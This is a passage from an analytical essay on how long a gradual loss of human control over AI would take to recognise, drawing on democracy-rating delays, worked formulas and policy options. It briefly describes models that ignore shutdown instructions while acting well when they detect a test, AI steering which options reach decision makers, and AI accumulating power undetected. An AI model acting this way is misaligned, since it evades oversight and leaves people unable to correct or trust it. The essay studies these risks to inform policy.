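The measure works less well if the board keeps five human members who always approve what an AI system recommends. Moon and Boudreaux recognize a version of this problem, which they call AI agenda control. In it, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide, and a list of board members would not reveal that influence.

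### How the delays in democracy ratings carry over to AI

Yearly reporting would also cause delays with AI, where they would probably matter more. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, came out in January 2025, and the second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out thirteen months later. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows more than ninefold in thirteen months. A yearly survey of how often Arden's doctors overrule a diagnostic system could describe a version that the hospitals had already replaced. This delay is the easiest to remove, because an auditor can collect such data every week.

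Coarse categories would also delay recognition. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every loan refusal at a bank. The loan officer spends twenty minutes on each refusal in 2027 and twenty seconds in 2031. The bank truthfully reports in both years that a person approved every refusal, so its reports don't show the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general danger that people keep formal authority but lose effective influence.

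Democracy ratings could miss a gradual loss of human control over government. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a speculative scenario in which elections continue and representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index could stay high in such a country because none of its five components measures who develops the policies.

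A regulator would be cautious about false alarms for a different reason than V-Dem is. Suppose the benefits office handles 10,000 cases a month and officials usually change one draft in ten. Chance alone would typically move that share by about 0.3 percentage points, so a drop to 9 percent would stand out within a month. V-Dem, with about five experts per questionnaire, can't measure anything this precisely. But the drop could also mean that the drafts had improved, and a regulator who didn't want to punish a good system would wait for stronger evidence.

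Waiting for an event, as Freedom House's scoring rules encourage, causes a related delay. In the *Policy myopia* scenario, governments keep turning to visible crises while slow erosion continues. A loan officer who reads a little less each month doesn't prompt an investigation the way an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers does.

Disputes over concepts would probably delay recognition of a gradual loss of control longer than they delay recognition of democratic backsliding. The *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it. It distinguishes active loss of control, where systems undermine human control, from passive loss, where people delegate decisions that are too complex, opaque or fast for them to oversee meaningfully. Arden's officials can still reject any draft, so two observers who agree on every fact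 could disagree about whether the officials have passively lost control.

Observers must also decide whose control counts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a government can gain control at its people's expense, and that several parties can lose control at the same time. A proposed index, *The AI Power Disparity Index*, would track how much power different actors have to shape the AI ecosystem. It could show a large shift of power from governments to companies even if people as a whole had as much control over AI as before.

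Revising past scores can hide how late a warning was, although it doesn't delay the warning itself. Revision could be more reliable for an office that keeps full logs than it is for democracies, because an auditor in 2031 could apply one standard to every year's records. Without logs, she would have to ask officials what they did in 2027, and their memories might change with later events, as Democrats' memories did in Bright Line Watch's survey. Nobody could retest the 2027 model either if its developer had withdrawn it by then.

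### A loss over ten years and a loss over one

Suppose an index of human control runs from 0 to 1 and falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.4. The index and numbers are invented. A yearly report declares a loss of control d = 1 year after the index has fallen by θ = 0.1. If the index falls by v a year, the earlier formulas give a time to recognition of θ/v + d and a loss at recognition of θ + v·d.

| Reporting rule | The fall takes ten years (v = 0.05) | The fall takes one year (v = 0.5) |
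| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold 0.1, publication after a year | 3 years, 0.15 lost | 1.2 years, all 0.5 lost |
| Threshold 0.05, publication after a year | 2 years, 0.10 lost | 1.1 years, all 0.5 lost |
| Threshold 0.1, publication after a month | 2.1 years, 0.10 lost | 3.4 months, 0.14 lost |

Under the first rule, the faster change appears in the report almost two years sooner than the slower one, but by then more than three times as much has been lost. The formula would give a loss of 0.6, more than the whole fall, because the change ends more than two months before publication.

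*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual risk leaves people time to understand it and respond, so much of the work can wait. For the ten-year change this looks right, since seven years remain after the declaration. It is less convincing if people have to act before some point of no return. Suppose they can still reverse a loss of up to L = 0.3, and that it takes them r years to respond after the declaration. They succeed only if

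v < (L − θ) / (d + r)

If publication and the response each take a year, people can stop only declines slower than 0.1 a year. With monthly publication and the same slow response, the limit rises to 0.18 a year, so faster reporting alone would not help against the one-year change. If people also responded within a month, the limit would be 1.2 a year. That is a lot to expect, given that the European Parliament took more than two years to adopt the raters' view that Hungary was an electoral autocracy.

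The loss could also accelerate, as AI capabilities have. If the same fall of 0.5 took ten years but the yearly loss doubled every year, the index would have fallen by only 0.06 after seven years, too little to declare in a yearly report. People who judged the pace by those seven years would expect the point of no return to be decades away. The loss would reach the threshold after 7.7 years but would not be declared until 8.7 years, when the index had fallen by 0.20. The point of no return would follow seven months later.

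### Reasons to expect shorter or longer delays

Machine logs should shorten the delay wherever organizations keep them. A computer can store every draft, every change an official makes and how long the file was open, whereas a judge who becomes more timid leaves no direct record of it. Auditors can also run tests whenever they like, such as putting a false claim in front of a benefits official. Democratic backsliding is harder to test for, because nobody can stage a fraudulent election to find out whether the courts would object.

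Many groups with different interests also watch AI, including customers, rival companies, security researchers and journalists. One of them may notice an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. If countries adopt AI at different speeds, as Jedlička expects, researchers can compare early adopters with late ones as a partial substitute for a baseline.

The comparison works only while some places still don't use AI. *Memetic Capture* (2026), which proposes an index of human influence on culture, compares the diversity of AI-generated culture with a baseline of human production in the same jurisdiction. Once most writers and musicians use AI, nobody can collect a new baseline. The benefits office has the same problem if it never recorded how its officials decided cases before it started using the AI system.

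Outsiders also can't use logs that a developer keeps to itself, as Anthropic's redactions showed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that an AI system automating research inside a company could accumulate power undetected, and that the threat could then unfold too quickly for society to respond.

Test results could also stay reassuring while behavior gets worse. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a model ignores instructions to stop in 2 percent of real cases and never recognizes a test. Its successor ignores them in 10 percent of real cases, but recognizes four out of five tests and behaves well in those. Testers would measure about 2 percent for both models, however often they tested.

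People who rate control over AI may rely on AI to do so. If five experts each have a typical error of 0.1 and their errors are independent, their average has an error of about 0.045. If they all consult the same chatbot and half of the variance in their errors becomes shared, the error of the average rises to about 0.077. The experts would also disagree less with one another, so their average would look more reliable even though it was less accurate. Such shared errors are plausible because a few companies supply most of the market. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that three companies accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces.

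The delay could shrink to weeks for a single AI system in an office that keeps logs and admits auditors. For a whole society, it is likely to be longer than the delay in recognizing democratic backsliding, because the missing baseline and disputed concepts matter most at that scale, and logs from thousands of separate offices do not show whether humans are losing control overall. Employment figures would not help much either. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents alone. The figures would count the human in such a team as employed, even if the team's work no longer reflected that person's values.

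### Acting on weak evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Acting early can also make a loss of control harder to recognize. If Arden had responded to the first worries about its benefits office by requiring officials to sign every decision, they would have signed, and the government would have had a reassuring statistic. Removing the rule later would have looked like an attack on human oversight, even if the signatures provided no real oversight.

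The evidence needed to justify a measure depends on how much would be lost by taking it. If C is the loss from acting now, B is the damage that acting now would prevent, and p is the probability that the warning is true, then acting is worthwhile when p·B is greater than C. If B is 100, a measure with a C of 2 is worthwhile when the warning has more than a 2 percent chance of being true, while one with a C of 60 needs more than 60 percent. These figures are invented, and in practice people will disagree most about B. Marginal Revolution would presumably put the probability of worldwide disempowerment very low, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* would subtract the benefits of handing decisions to well-aligned systems.

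Cheap measures that also produce evidence are the easiest to justify, such as keeping logs and testing an office's officials with planted errors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for monitoring indicators early because loss of control will probably emerge gradually. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping people who know how to do the work. Keeping those people costs more than logging, but it also delays the point of no return, which helps even if the warning comes late.

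Reversing a loss of control would be much harder once it had spread through the economy and the state. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, takes the thesis seriously but knows of no good solution and finds all the known options horrible. A government that shares his view might demand strong evidence before choosing any of them, and if the change is fast or accelerating, that evidence could arrive after the point of no return.
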